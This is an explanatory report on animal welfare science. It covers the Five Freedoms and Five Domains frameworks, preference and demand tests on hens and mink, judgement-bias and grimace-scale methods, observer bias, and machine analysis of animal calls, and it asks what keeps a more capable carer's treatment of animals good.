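# What animal welfare science shows about a stronger party's care for a weaker one

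## The question, the four settings and what welfare means

Animal welfare science is the study of how well animals' lives go for the animals themselves, especially where people control how they live. The field began more from public unease than from scientific curiosity. In 1964 the British campaigner Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, an attack on the new factory-like ways of raising livestock. The outcry led the British government to set up a committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell, according to *Understanding the Five Domains Model of Animal Welfare*, a teaching module from the University of Edinburgh's Jeanne Marchig International Centre for Animal Welfare Education. The committee reported in 1965. In the roughly sixty years since, researchers have studied animals whose keepers decide what they eat, where they sleep, whom they live with and often when they die.

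Their work amounts to a long record of relationships in which one party is far more capable than the other and the weaker party cannot speak for itself. This report asks what makes the stronger party's care good, and what keeps it good when money gets tight, the novelty wears off or nobody is watching. Answering this requires comparing care arrangements, which are standing ways of securing good treatment, such as affection, written rules, inspection or giving the animal a choice.

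### Two gaps between carer and animal

The capability gap is the difference between what the carer and the animal can understand, plan and do. The communication gap is the animal's inability to state its needs or complaints in a form the carer must understand. A dog can communicate by whining at a door, for example, but nobody is obliged to open it.

*A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns* (Fraser, Weary and colleagues, 1997) describes two cases in which the communication gap differs while the capability gap is nearly the same. A calf that drinks from a bucket gets enough milk but may keep trying to suck on its neighbours, presumably because calves once needed a strong urge to suck in order to feed at all. A pig in a poorly ventilated barn breathes ammonia at levels that damage its lungs and airways, yet pigs do little to avoid the gas and seem not to mind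 it until the damage is far advanced. One farmer could own both animals and understand more than either by about the same margin, yet would easily see what the calf wants and get little early warning from the pig's behaviour.

The capability gap can also change on its own. If a farmer gets a gas meter and a vet who examines lungs after slaughter, the farmer understands far more about the barn's air, while the pig shows no more signs of lung damage than before. This wider gap could help the pig, because people are likely to detect the damage in time only by using the same superior abilities that let them shut pigs in a barn. Whether they use those abilities to help the pig depends a good deal on what they want from it.

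### What people want from the animals, and how many there are

Laboratories use animals to gain knowledge, to get evidence that a product is safe, and occasionally to obtain a substance that the animal's body makes. In 2023, laboratories in the European Union and Norway used 7.97 million animals that had not been used before, 9.6 per cent fewer than in 2018, according to the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026). Mice made up 44.6 per cent of them and fish about a third; there were also 8,352 dogs and about 4,400 monkeys and other primates. Slightly under 9 per cent of all uses were classed as "severe". These include the routine production of antibodies in the abdomens of living mice, which takes place almost entirely in France. Researchers have reason to want healthy animals, because illness makes the data less reliable, but the experiment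 itself may involve making the animal ill.

Farmers want meat, milk and eggs at a price that buyers will pay. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on United Nations data, puts the number of land animals slaughtered in 2024 at 87.9 billion. The total rose by about 1.85 per cent in a year, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. Most of the animals were chickens, and the 4.2 billion ducks outnumbered pigs, sheep and cows combined. The United Nations records fish only by weight, so the number of individuals has to be estimated. Fishcount estimates that 133 billion farmed fish (range 86 to 181 billion) and 630 billion farmed crustaceans (range 310 to 950 billion) were killed in 2022. Neither figure includes animals that died during rearing.

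People mostly want company from companion animals. The number of pet dogs in the United States rose from 52.9 million in 1996 to 87.3 million in 2025, according to the *Chart of the month* of the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA). American households also own 76.3 million cats, according to *AVMA marks National Pet Week* (2026) from the veterinary news outlet dvm360. *European Pet Population and Market Data 2024* (2026), a survey by the pet food industry federation FEDIAF, reports 306 million pets in 140 million European households, about half of all households there. The world's slaughterhouses kill as many land animals in two days as there are dogs and cats in the United States and pets in Europe combined. Animals whose carers are fond of them are therefore a small minority of kept animals.

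Wild animals are a looser category, because people usually want their land, their flesh or the survival of their species, and seldom want anything from the individual. *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* (Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell, 2021) gives a median estimate of about 50 billion wild birds, but the mean of the same calculation is 428 billion, so the figure is rough. For mammals, the better-known measure is weight. Wild mammals weighed around 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, about as much as humanity and its domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025). People and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals are down to 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's summary of the same work. People also catch between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish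 a year, a high proportion of them to feed farmed animals, and generally kill them without stunning. Those figures come from Compassion in World Farming (2024), a campaigning organisation whose research manager co-wrote the underlying study. These fish are wholly under human control for the last minutes or hours of their lives, but no particular person is responsible for their care.

These numbers cannot be added together, because the slaughter and catch figures are deaths in a year, while the pet and bird figures are animals alive at one time.

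### Three conceptions of welfare and a pacing bear

Fraser and colleagues begin with two dog owners who meet on a walk. One dog has regular veterinary care, two low-fat meals a day and a leash. The other has burrs in its coat, gets plenty of food at irregular times and has never worn a collar. Cars killed its owner's previous two dogs. Each owner feels sorry for the other's dog. Both have their facts right, but they disagree about what a good life for a dog consists of, and scientists have split along similar lines.

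Some people judge welfare by how well the body functions, so an animal fares well if it is healthy and grows and breeds normally. Many farmers and vets lean this way. The animal scientist John McGlone held the strictest version, on which welfare is poor only when disturbed physiology impairs survival or reproduction. On his view, pain and fear that impair neither would not matter, which is hard to reconcile with the reasons people began worrying about animals.

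Others judge welfare by affective states, which are pleasant or unpleasant feelings such as comfort, fear or pain. Ian Duncan, a leading defender of this view, argued that nothing can affect an animal's welfare without affecting how it feels. Fraser and colleagues test this view with the example of a smoker. Cigarettes give the smoker pleasure and relieve distress, and the lung damage may cause little suffering for years. On a strict reading of Duncan's definition, smoking may therefore improve the smoker's welfare while ruining their health. Duncan acknowledged that his definition produces such anomalies.

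On the natural-living conception, an animal should be able to live according to its kind. A crude version requires it to perform every behaviour in its repertoire, which cannot be right, because a piglet's repertoire includes huddling in the cold and calling in distress when it is alone. Fraser and colleagues fix this by treating an animal's nature as a set of conditional rules, such as huddling when cold and panting when hot. A pig then needs to be able to huddle if it gets cold, but does not need to be cold.

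The conceptions often agree. A starving animal, for example, does badly on all of them. But they can disagree when something improves how an animal's body works and makes the animal feel worse. Keepers of some farmed animals ration their feed to prevent obesity, lameness and heart trouble, and this leaves the animals persistently hungry, as the Jeanne Marchig International Centre for Animal Welfare Education points out.

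A harder case is a zoo bear that has a healthy weight and normal blood tests but walks the same few metres of fence from opening to closing time. Nothing is wrong with it by McGlone's criterion. Other scientists who start from functioning would be less ready to call its welfare acceptable. Gary Moberg proposed looking for early signs of coming harm, such as weakened immunity, and Donald Broom and a co-author were willing to treat a certain amount of stereotyped behaviour, such as pacing, as enough on its own to indicate poor welfare. Any such threshold is hard to set because the body's responses range continuously from trivial adjustment to disease, with no biological boundary where welfare begins to suffer.

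Someone who judges welfare by feelings will look at the pacing. It is a stereotypy, a repeated, unvarying movement with no evident purpose, and Fraser and colleagues suggest that such movements may reflect a persisting urge to do things that no longer serve a function. The bear is fed from a bucket, but it may still have the drive to go and find food. If so, it could be frustrated for most of its waking life with no mark on its body. This is a fairly good inference, but we can't tell from the pacing alone which feeling lies behind it or how strong that feeling is. A defender of natural living would object to the enclosure whatever the bear feels, but that gives the zoo little guidance, because going hungry in a bad year is also natural.

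No experiment can settle which of these judges is right. Fraser and colleagues make the same point with sows tethered in stalls. One observer thinks the sows are well off because they are healthy and breed efficiently. Two others think they are badly off, one because the sows sound frustrated and escape when they can, the other because pigs don't belong in stalls. Science can, however, sort the problems by cause. The bear is probably like the bucket-fed calf, which has an adaptation that no longer serves a purpose, so it feels bad even though its body may never be harmed. The pig exposed to ammonia faces a danger for which evolution gave it no defence, so its body is harmed, perhaps without the pig ever feeling bad. An animal in cold too severe for its defences both feels and functions badly. Fraser (1995), in *Science, values and animal welfare*, concludes that scientists should stop trying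 to compute an animal's overall welfare and concentrate on identifying, correcting and preventing problems. By that advice, the bear has a problem despite its normal blood tests, and the zoo can start work on it without first settling the philosophical question.

Welfare here means how well an animal's life is going for the animal, in body and in feeling. Naturalness counts only as a clue to what the animal may be missing. The philosopher Bernard Rollin would call this definition too narrow, because fulfilling an animal's nature matters beyond pleasure and pain. Kat Littlewood, a veterinary specialist at Massey University in New Zealand, uses a narrower one in *Challenge, choice, and control provide opportunities for animals*, where she counts only the animal's mental experiences as its welfare.

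All of this assumes that animals have feelings. For much of the twentieth century, many scientists who studied behaviour would not assume this, because nobody can observe a feeling directly. Fraser and colleagues reply that this was a position on method rather than a finding, since no test could refute it. The argument for animal feelings is that they are useful, since pain makes an animal protect an injury and fear makes it avoid danger. Animals that face the same problems as people, and react in similar ways, plausibly have similar feelings. Scientists therefore look for evidence of feeling in what animals choose, what they avoid, the sounds they make and how their bodies respond to stress. How much animals feel remains uncertain. In 1997 Fraser and colleagues knew of no accepted way to measure the pleasure that a caged bird loses by not flying, or to weigh a sick dog's suffering against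 its enjoyment of being alive. It is also uncertain which animals feel. Compassion in World Farming describes the sentience of fish as widely accepted. The European laboratory statistics cover fish, octopuses and octopuses' relatives, but not crustaceans, which people farm by the hundred billion.

### The arrangements and the test

People have tried a good many ways of securing decent treatment for animals, usually several at once:

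- Affection: the carer is fond of the animal and treats it well for that reason.
- Written standards: someone sets down what every animal of a kind must have, as in the British list called the Five Freedoms.
- Measured outcomes: people check the animals themselves, for instance for lameness, wounds or fear of humans, and act on what they find.
- Trained carers: those who handle the animals learn how to do it well.
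- The carer's own interest: good treatment pays, because a healthy animal grows faster or gives cleaner data.
- Control for the animal: the animal can change what happens to it by its own actions, for example by walking away.
- Inspection: an outsider comes to look.
- Enforcement and advocates: someone can penalise bad care, or argue the animal's case before those who can.
- Leaving alone: people stay out of the animal's life.

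An arrangement holds up if the animals' own measured condition stays good even though they cannot complain, care is a burden on the carer, and outsiders seldom look. Almost any arrangement works when care is no burden and the public is watching. These three conditions are ordinary on a farm at night, in a laboratory's holding room, or in a flat where the owner is out for ten hours a day.

The test is based on the animal's condition because good intentions are a poor guide to it. Nearly 80 per cent of American dog owners consider their dogs members of the family, according to veterinary association figures reported by dvm360, yet more than half of the country's dogs and cats are overweight or obese. Few of those owners can have meant any harm. Pets also tend to hide signs of illness until the disease is more advanced, so a devoted owner can believe for some time that a sick animal is well.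 Littlewood adds that the bond between owner and pet is centred on the human, with people kissing and cuddling their animals on the assumption that the animals feel the same way about it. Resources such as food, space and veterinary visits don't measure welfare either, because welfare is the state the animal is in after people have provided them.

Death rates are a crude guide to that state, according to the Edinburgh module, and body condition, wounds, parasites and changes in behaviour give earlier warning. Animals do not signal some harms, such as the harm to the pig's lungs, so somebody has to know to look for them. As Fraser argued in 1995, the separate measurements do not combine into one objective score. Livestock outdoors can behave more normally than livestock indoors, and have more room and less respiratory disease, but they face bad weather, predators and illnesses that nobody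 notices. The comparison is easy if one arrangement is better for the animals on every measure, but if the choice is between healthy lungs and shelter from the cold, someone other than the animals has to decide how much each is worth.

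## Finding out what an animal needs when it cannot say

People who make decisions for an animal can guess wrong even when they know the species and mean well. The Brambell committee advised farmers against using fine hexagonal mesh for the floors of battery cages and recommended a heavier rectangular mesh instead. In 1973 two poultry researchers, Hughes and Black, let hens move freely between cages with different floors. The hens spent more of their time on the fine mesh, perhaps because finer wire supports a foot at more points.

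The hens could not say whether they disliked the committee's floor, but they could walk off it, and the researchers could time how long they stayed. Welfare scientists call this a preference test. It lets an animal choose between options, sometimes by making it work to reach one. Researchers can learn something about what hens prefer this way without knowing what it is like to be a hen. But Hughes and Black offered only cage floors, so their experiment could not show whether the hens would have preferred earth, or how strongly they disliked any of the floors.

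### What animals choose

In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), the zoologist Marian Dawkins applied the method to the cage itself. She gave hens continuous access to a commercial battery cage and a large pen with wood shavings on the floor, and was surprised to find no preference. She suggested that the hens may not have regarded the two as different enough, since both were indoors. When she offered a cage and an outside run, the hens clearly preferred the run. But hens from battery cages chose it only after they had got used to it, so someone who tested them just once might have concluded that hens like cages.

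Most farmed animals have known only one kind of housing, which complicates preference tests. Researchers can repeat a test until the novelty wears off, but they can't change how an adult hen was raised.

Dawkins also made hens choose between space and flooring. *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (1978) reported that hens preferred a larger cage to a smaller one and a grass floor to a wire one, but chose a small cage with grass over a larger cage with wire. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (1981), she found that hens would enter cages so small that they could hardly turn round if that gave them access to litter, the loose material they scratch and bathe in. She concluded that farmers could improve housing considerably even where they could not add much space.

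But *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types* (Lagadic and Faure, 1987) reported nearly the opposite ranking. The study used operant conditioning, in which an animal performs a learned action to obtain something, and the hens gave litter a low priority compared with a bigger cage. Both results could be right. How much space a hen will give up for litter presumably depends on how much of each it already has, what it is used to, and how the experimenter makes it choose. If so, no single figure for how much space a hen will trade for litter applies in all conditions, and farmers have reason to doubt anyone who quotes one.

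Animals may also make choices that harm them later. A dog will eat chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs, and the pigs described earlier do little to avoid the ammonia that damages their lungs. Preference tests are therefore a good guide to comfort but unreliable for detecting slow harm. Even a consistent preference may be trivial. A person can choose tea over coffee every morning and not suffer when there is only coffee.

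### What animals will pay

Demand tests deal with this last problem by making an animal work harder for each resource, for example by pushing a heavier door or pressing a lever more times. The experimenter then sees how far the animal's use of the resource falls. Economists measure this response as the elasticity of demand, which here means the change in the logarithm of visits divided by the change in the logarithm of the effort required.

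Suppose an animal visits each of two compartments 20 times a day, and the experimenter then doubles the effort needed to enter each one. Daily visits to the first fall to 18, and visits to the second fall to 8.

First compartment: ln(18/20) ÷ ln(2) = −0.105 ÷ 0.693 ≈ −0.15

Second compartment: ln(8/20) ÷ ln(2) = −0.916 ÷ 0.693 ≈ −1.3

An elasticity near zero means that the animal visits nearly as often when each visit takes more effort, much as people keep buying bread or rice when prices rise. Its total effort on the first compartment rises from 20 units to 36. An elasticity below −1 means that the animal cuts its visits so much that its total effort falls, as it does for the second compartment, from 20 units to 16. Demand for the first compartment is inelastic, which suggests that it matters more to the animal. Counting visits only at the original level of effort would have ranked the two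 compartments as equal.

The best-known use of the method concerns mink, which people farm for fur in wire cages about 90 centimetres long. Wild mink dive and swim after prey. Opponents of fur farming argued that caged mink must be frustrated, while its defenders pointed to their excellent health and breeding. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) drew some evidence from the mink's own choices. They housed eight males and eight females singly, each in a farm cage with doors to seven further compartments. One contained a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. Others contained a second nest of hay, a raised platform, toys such as tennis balls, a plastic tunnel, or novel objects, such as traffic cones, that the researchers changed every day. The seventh was empty, to test how hard the mink would work for extra space alone. Over six weeks, the researchers increased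 the weight on the doors in steps from zero to 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight for seven days.

The pool ranked first on all four measures. The mink spent the most total effort on it, would push the heaviest doors to reach it, and cut their visits to it least as the doors got heavier. It also gave the greatest consumer surplus, an economist's estimate of how much a good is worth to the buyer beyond what the buyer pays.

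Mason and colleagues then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent when the mink had no food and by 34 per cent when they had no pool, but it did not rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. The researchers reported no significant difference between the responses to losing food and losing the pool. This is the most quoted part of the study and probably the weakest. Fourteen animals are too few to show that two responses are equal. The manuscript version, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, also gives a test value (t = 2.47) that would normally count as significant with 14 animals, so either the value is a misprint or the responses did differ.

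*To swim or not to swim*, a 2008 review by Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, confirmed that most mink work hard for a bath, but also found that some never use one. In one study, 14 of 40 mink with free access to a bath never got in, and in another, mink took longer to reach their food when the only route lay through water. When a different team had mink press a lever up to 60 times for either water or a running wheel, demand for both fell equally little as the number of presses rose. Most studies found that a pool did not reduce stereotypies. In 2006, Warburton and Mason again shut mink out and saw them scrabble at the door, but measured no significant hormone response. Vinke and colleagues add that a closed door might upset an animal whatever lies behind it, although that would not explain why the mink in the 2001 study stayed so calm when they lost a nest.

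Counting visits also has a flaw. In an earlier experiment by Cooper and Mason, mink that had to work harder to reach the pool went less often but swam more on each visit. In the invented example, the animal that made only eight visits might have stayed longer each time, and the −1.3 would then understate how much it valued the compartment.

Nearly all the mink in these tests were already familiar with the pool, which matters most when deciding what to do on a farm. Vinke and colleagues conclude that swimming is probably not an innate need, and that mink come to want water by using it. A mink that has never swum may therefore not miss it. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, a 2017 paper on the same dispute, finds that mink consistently value swimming water highly in demand experiments, but that the evidence as a whole is mixed. So the demand tests are good evidence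 that a pool would give most mink something they value, and weaker evidence that mink without one are suffering. Young mink with a pool also played more, which is a reason to provide one whether or not swimming is an innate need.

### How animals judge an uncertain signal

Wanting something is different from feeling bad, and measuring stress hormones is not enough to tell them apart. The mink with the biggest rise in cortisol were also those whose activity had increased most, so exertion may explain some of the rise. Judgement-bias tests are meant to measure mood more directly. They are based on the finding that anxious or depressed people tend to expect the worse outcome when a situation is ambiguous.

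Harding, Paul and Mendl devised the first animal version in 2004. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, a 2024 review, describes how they trained rats to press a lever after one tone to earn a reward, and to leave it alone after another to avoid a burst of white noise. Then they played a tone in between. A rat that pressed was acting as if it expected the reward, and one that held back as if it expected the noise. Rats living in unpredictable cage conditions held back more than the others. The test is attractive because it might detect good moods as well as bad ones, in an animal that is not being hurt or deprived at the time.

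Many researchers took up the test, and *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) pooled 71 studies of 22 species, from bees to monkeys. Animals in better conditions were more "optimistic" on average, but the effect was small, at 0.20 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.37). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random animal from the better conditions would be more optimistic than a random animal from the worse conditions about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. Results varied widely between studies. The average rose to about 0.6 when the team kept only the signal with the largest effect in the expected direction from each comparison. This is partly justified, because mood should matter little when the animal knows exactly what a tone means, but picking the largest effects will raise almost any average.

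Drugs that change mood in people offer a stricter test, since their effect does not depend on a scientist's opinion of a cage. Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, combined 20 articles covering 27 drugs. Across all the data, the drugs had no significant effect (0.24, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.53). The effect became significant, at 0.40, after the team removed drugs that act on the adrenaline system, which had shifted the animals' responses opposite to the predicted direction. The team gave reasons for removing these drugs, but decided to do so after seeing the results. More encouragingly, when people take a version of the judgement bias test, their answers correlate with how anxious they say they are.

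The underlying difficulty is what Lagisz and colleagues call the problem of ground truth. To check whether a test detects bad moods, researchers need animals they know are in a bad mood, but they have no independent way of knowing this. They generally assume that the stressed group feels worse than the control group. If the test finds no difference, the test may have failed, or the treatment may not have bothered the animals. Positive results also have rival explanations. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, a 2023 paper, argues that a change in how strongly animals respond across the whole range of signals could produce the same pattern.

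Tests of this kind can easily mislead. *Living the good life?*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment with horses trained by negative reinforcement, meaning that the trainer removes pressure when the horse obeys. These horses judged ambiguous signals more favourably than horses trained with rewards, but this may be simply because the food in the test was a pleasant change for them. Anyone who took the result at face value would favour the harsher training.

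For now, judgment bias tasks are useful for comparing groups of animals but not much use for telling how one particular animal feels. They also require training the animals first, which often takes a long time. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*, a review from October 2026, covers 32 studies of dogs but does not pool their results because the studies' methods varied too much.

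### Pain in the face

Detecting pain is more urgent than detecting a low mood. Vets commonly warn that prey animals hide pain because predators pick out the weak. This is plausible but hard to test, since perfectly hidden pain leaves nothing to observe. Part of the difficulty lies with the observers. People watching rabbits, for example, look mainly at the face, although the first signs of pain that researchers identified in rabbits were in the body.

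An animal's face can also show pain. In *Coding of facial expressions of pain in the laboratory mouse* (2010), Langford, Bailey and colleagues adapted a system that doctors use for babies. They filmed mice before and after a painful injection of acetic acid, and people trained to read expressions compared the frames. Scientific American's *Mice pull pained expressions* lists the five signs they found: narrowed eyes, a bulging nose, bulging cheeks, pulled-back ears and moved whiskers. In the resulting mouse grimace scale, an observer scores each sign and averages the five. Scores were reliably higher for photographs of mice in pain.

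A companion scale for rats followed a year later. *The Rat Grimace Scale* (2011) reports scores that tracked pain over time, including after surgery, and fell further at higher doses of painkiller. This is better evidence than most judgement-bias studies can offer, because an expression that disappears when a drug blocks pain probably has something to do with pain. Lame chickens provide similar evidence when they pick out feed containing a painkiller.

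The scales have limits in daily use. *Mouse grimace scale*, guidance from NC3Rs, the British centre for replacing, reducing and refining animal experiments, tells staff to score only awake animals and to watch each for a short period so that they don't count a passing expression. The observer can also change the animal's expression. In 2014 Sorge and colleagues found that mice in pain grimaced less when a man, or even a T-shirt he had worn, was in the room. Women had no such effect. The researchers concluded that the smell of a male stressed the mice and that the stress dulled the pain. The mice were therefore feeling less pain rather than hiding it, but a man who checked them and saw relaxed faces would have been wrong about how they felt for the rest of the day.

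### What observers expect to see

Each of these methods ends with a person recording what an animal did, and people tend to see what they expect. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) showed this by training veterinary students in three standard ways of scoring behaviour, then having them watch each recording twice. The researchers altered the second copy slightly so that nobody would recognise it, and gave true information about the animals with one copy and false information with the other.

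Students scored identical animal behaviour twice, and their scores changed with what they believed about the animals or their conditions. They recorded a higher ratio of friendly to hostile contacts among pigs when they believed the pigs had been bred for sociability. They scored cattle as panting harder when they thought the day was 5°C warmer than it was. They saw more positive and fewer negative emotions in hens they believed were from an organic farm, and the size of this bias was related to their own opinions about organic and conventional farming. Students may be more suggestible than experienced scientists, but these students had just been trained. A farmer or pet owner judging an animal's mood usually has no training and has more at stake in the answer.

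Counting behaviour instead of rating it should reduce observer bias, but perhaps not by enough. Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024, *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*) showed 81 students the same one-minute video of about 200 pigeons. Each student chose two birds and counted their pecks. Students who said they expected hungry pigeons counted about 11 pecks a minute, and those who expected well-fed ones counted about 7. The average for birds picked at random was 1.3. Much of the excess arose because students chose birds that were busy eating.

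This experiment is less conclusive than the one by Tuyttens and colleagues. Keaney and colleagues randomly assigned the students to read that the pigeons were hungry or full, but 24 of the 81 expected the opposite of what they had read, and the assigned text made no detectable difference. The students stated their expectations after counting, so some may have seen a lot of pecking and decided the birds must be hungry.

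A simple remedy is blinding, which means that whoever scores the animals does not know which group each one belongs to. Keaney and colleagues cite reviews in which fewer than 15 per cent of life science papers reported blinding, and a comparison in which experiments without it found effects 27 per cent larger. Only a quarter of the results that Lagisz and colleagues pooled came from trials that reported blinding, although it made no clear difference to the size of the effect in their data. Blinding is rarely possible on a farm or in a home, because the person who looks at the animal is the one who housed it.

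### Machines that read calls and faces

Researchers have turned to machine learning partly because a computer's scoring is not swayed by whether a hen is organic. Early software for the rat grimace scale took over the tedious job of finding video frames in which the face was visible, but people still did the scoring. Newer systems do the scoring as well. In 2022 Briefer and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, recorded in situations from suckling to slaughter, and it sorted pleasant from unpleasant ones with about 92 per cent accuracy. Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025) extended this to seven hoofed species, including cattle, sheep, goats and horses as well as pigs, and a single model reached about 89 per cent. For faces, British researchers have been developing a system called Intellipig, which photographs pigs as they come to feed and alerts the farmer to signs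 of pain or distress.

The 92 per cent accuracy score for pig calls means that the software agreed with the researchers' labels 92 per cent of the time. The researchers decided which calls were unpleasant from the situation in which the pig made them, counting castration as bad and suckling as good. Few people would dispute those two labels, but the software learns doubtful labels in the same way. A model trained on the hen scores from the experiment by Tuyttens and colleagues would learn to reproduce the students' opinions of organic farming, and would apply them more consistently than the students did. Such a model also cannot recognise a state that nobody thought to label.

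So machine reading narrows the communication gap in practice, although the gap mostly remains in principle. A microphone that works all night in a barn with a thousand pigs is very useful to a carer who already accepts that screaming piglets are in trouble. But the farmer can still ignore the alert, and pigs that breathe ammonia without distress would never set it off.

Better labels would help more than better software. Researchers could train models on the calls animals make when they reach a compartment they have worked to enter, or on faces filmed before and after a painkiller. The software would then learn more from what the animals did and how their bodies responded, and less from people's guesses about how the situation felt.

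## Writing the needs down as a standard

Few carers will run a preference test or score a mouse's facial expressions. Research usually reaches them, if at all, as a written standard. Whoever writes the standard has to decide which needs to list and how to check that they are met.

### From five movements to five freedoms

The Brambell committee had to write such a list in 1965 with very little research to go on. Harrison's *Animal Machines* had drawn public attention to close confinement, and the committee's best-known recommendation was that an animal should be free to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom itself and stretch its limbs.

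In *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology* (1967), the committee's chairman repeated its main reason for acting, which was that people who keep a creature "wholly and continuously under control" take on total responsibility for it. He often heard that an animal which keeps growing or laying cannot be suffering, and replied that active people who have to stay still for a while also put on weight but do not take it as a sign of contentment. He also often heard that nobody should interfere with farming until scientists had proved that the animals suffer. He called this "absolute nonsense", since parents do not measure a child's suffering before they act on it.

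Still, a hungry animal with an untreated wound can make all five movements in a bare concrete pen. In 1979 the government's new Farm Animal Welfare Council (FAWC) adopted a wider list at the urging of the veterinary scientist John Webster. The list covered food and water, comfort and shelter, injury and disease, normal behaviour, and fear. In 1993 the council revised the wording and attached a practical provision to each freedom, according to RSPCA Australia's *What are the Five Freedoms of animal welfare?* The pairs below follow FAWC's *Report on the Welfare of Laying Hens* (1997).

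| Freedom | Provision |
|---|---|
| From hunger and thirst | Ready access to fresh water, and a diet that keeps the animal fully healthy and vigorous |
| From discomfort | A suitable environment, with shelter and a comfortable place to rest |
| From pain, injury and disease | Prevention, or rapid diagnosis and treatment |
| To express normal behaviour | Enough space, proper facilities and company of the animal's own kind |
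| From fear and distress | Conditions and treatment that avoid mental suffering |

Pairing the freedoms with duties probably explains much of the list's success. The freedoms apply equally to a hen, a horse or a laboratory rat, and few people would openly argue for hunger or fear. The duties give a stockman tasks he can carry out, such as checking the water and calling the vet, which "freedom from disease" alone does not. Lawmakers also found the list easy to borrow. Faunalytics' *Five Freedoms, Five Decades Later* names Nicaragua, Mexico, Austria, Bulgaria, Norway, Turkey, Slovenia and England among the countries whose laws cite or echo it. England's Animal Welfare Act 2006 kept the duties without the absolute freedoms, so a keeper must take reasonable steps to meet an animal's needs as far as good practice requires.

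Later versions of the standard reproduce the freedoms more accurately than the provisions. The teaching module from the Jeanne Marchig International Centre for Animal Welfare Education swaps two of the provisions, putting space and company under freedom from fear. RSPCA Australia lists "prevention through rapid diagnosis", although diagnosis comes too late to prevent the disease.

### Ideals and minimums

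Taken literally, the freedoms are impossible to grant. An animal that never felt hungry would not eat and would starve, as McCulloch (2012) notes in *A Critique of FAWC's Five Freedoms*. In *The 2020 Five Domains Model*, Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues (2020) describe hunger, thirst, breathlessness and pain as "survival-critical" feelings, which drive an animal to correct something wrong in its body and fade once it has done so. A carer can keep hunger brief but should not want to abolish it. The freedoms also conflict with each other. For example, a shepherd has to frighten a lame ewe by catching her to relieve the pain in her foot.

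FAWC replied that the freedoms describe ideal states and do not define acceptable welfare. This answers the literal objection but leaves a more serious one. McCulloch thinks that stating ideals helped the list spread, but also meant that it couldn't be used to determine what level of welfare is good enough. A farmer whose hens go hungry for an hour and one whose hens are hungry all day both fall short of the ideal, and the list sets no threshold that only the second fails to meet.

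People also disagree about whether the Five Freedoms are rights or guidance. In *The Five Freedoms of Animal Welfare are Rights* (2014), the philosopher Clare McCausland defended the claim in the title. Webster, who had done most to get the list adopted, described it in 2016 as "a memorable set of signposts to right action". His earlier review, *Farm Animal Welfare* (2001), weighed respect for farm animals alongside respect for consumers, farmers and the living environment. The disagreement matters most when care is expensive. If a sow has a right to behave normally, the price of a bigger pen is a poor excuse for denying it, but if the freedom is only guidance, a farmer can agree with it for thirty years without building the pen. Governments have mostly treated the list as Webster did, which made it easier to adopt and easier to fall short of.

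Another complaint is that four of the five freedoms are freedoms from something bad. FAWC later made this criticism itself, and RSPCA Australia, which adopted the list in 1993, has since rewritten its policy to include positive experiences. McCulloch replies that an animal that truly had all five freedoms would have good welfare from its own point of view. He may be right about the ideal, but in practice someone working through a list of harms to prevent is likely to stop when no harm is visible.

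In 2009 FAWC proposed sorting farm animals' lives into three grades: a life not worth living, a life worth living and a good life. It wanted the middle grade to become the legal minimum, according to *Recent Reports and Comments*, a digest from the Universities Federation for Animal Welfare. It also called for an increasing proportion of animals to have a good life, according to its successor, the Farm Animal Welfare Committee. Applying the grades requires weighing an animal's pleasures against its pains, and no accepted method for this exists.

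There was also no agreed account of what good welfare is, beyond the absence of bad welfare. Jean-Loup Rault and colleagues tried to supply one in *A consensus on the definition of positive animal welfare* (2025). They define it as an animal flourishing through mostly positive mental states and through developing competence and resilience. The wording should suit both scientists who care mainly about feelings and those who care about how well an animal copes. But the definition does not settle how to judge the welfare of a lapdog that is content all day but panics in any new situation. It also leaves open how much flourishing a keeper owes an animal.

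### One horse and the Five Domains

The Five Domains model separates an animal's feelings from their causes, whereas the Five Freedoms list a feeling (hunger) alongside a cause (injury). David Mellor and a co-author devised the model in 1994 to assess harm to animals in research, and New Zealand's ethics committees have had to use it since 1997. An assessor gathers evidence in four domains (nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions), then infers what the animal probably feels. Those feelings make up the fifth domain, mental state.

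Suppose a mare spends 23 hours a day in a stable. Under nutrition, the assessor finds fresh water and a concentrated feed that contains everything she needs. Under physical environment, the bedding is damp and smells of ammonia, and she cannot get away from it. Under health, she is unfit but sound. The stable door has a sharp edge, which the assessor records as a risk but not as pain, because the mare has no wound and Mellor and colleagues require evidence from the animal before an assessor infers a feeling.

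Behavioural interactions cover her dealings with her surroundings, other animals and people. She finishes her feed quickly, although horses are motivated to graze for much of the day. She can hear other horses but cannot join them, and she backs into a corner when the groom comes in.

The assessor then grades the animal's mental state. The evidence suggests frustration, loneliness, some fear of the groom and some discomfort from the air. Each feeling gets a grade from A (no impact) to E (very severe), depending on how strong it is and how long it lasts. The loneliness might get a D and the discomfort a B. The assessor enters each feeling under only one domain to avoid counting it twice.

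Good experiences have their own scale, from 0 to +++. Giving the mare a daily hour in the paddock does not raise the score by itself. The hour scores 0 if she spends it standing at the gate, but it might score ++ if she grazes and nuzzles another horse.

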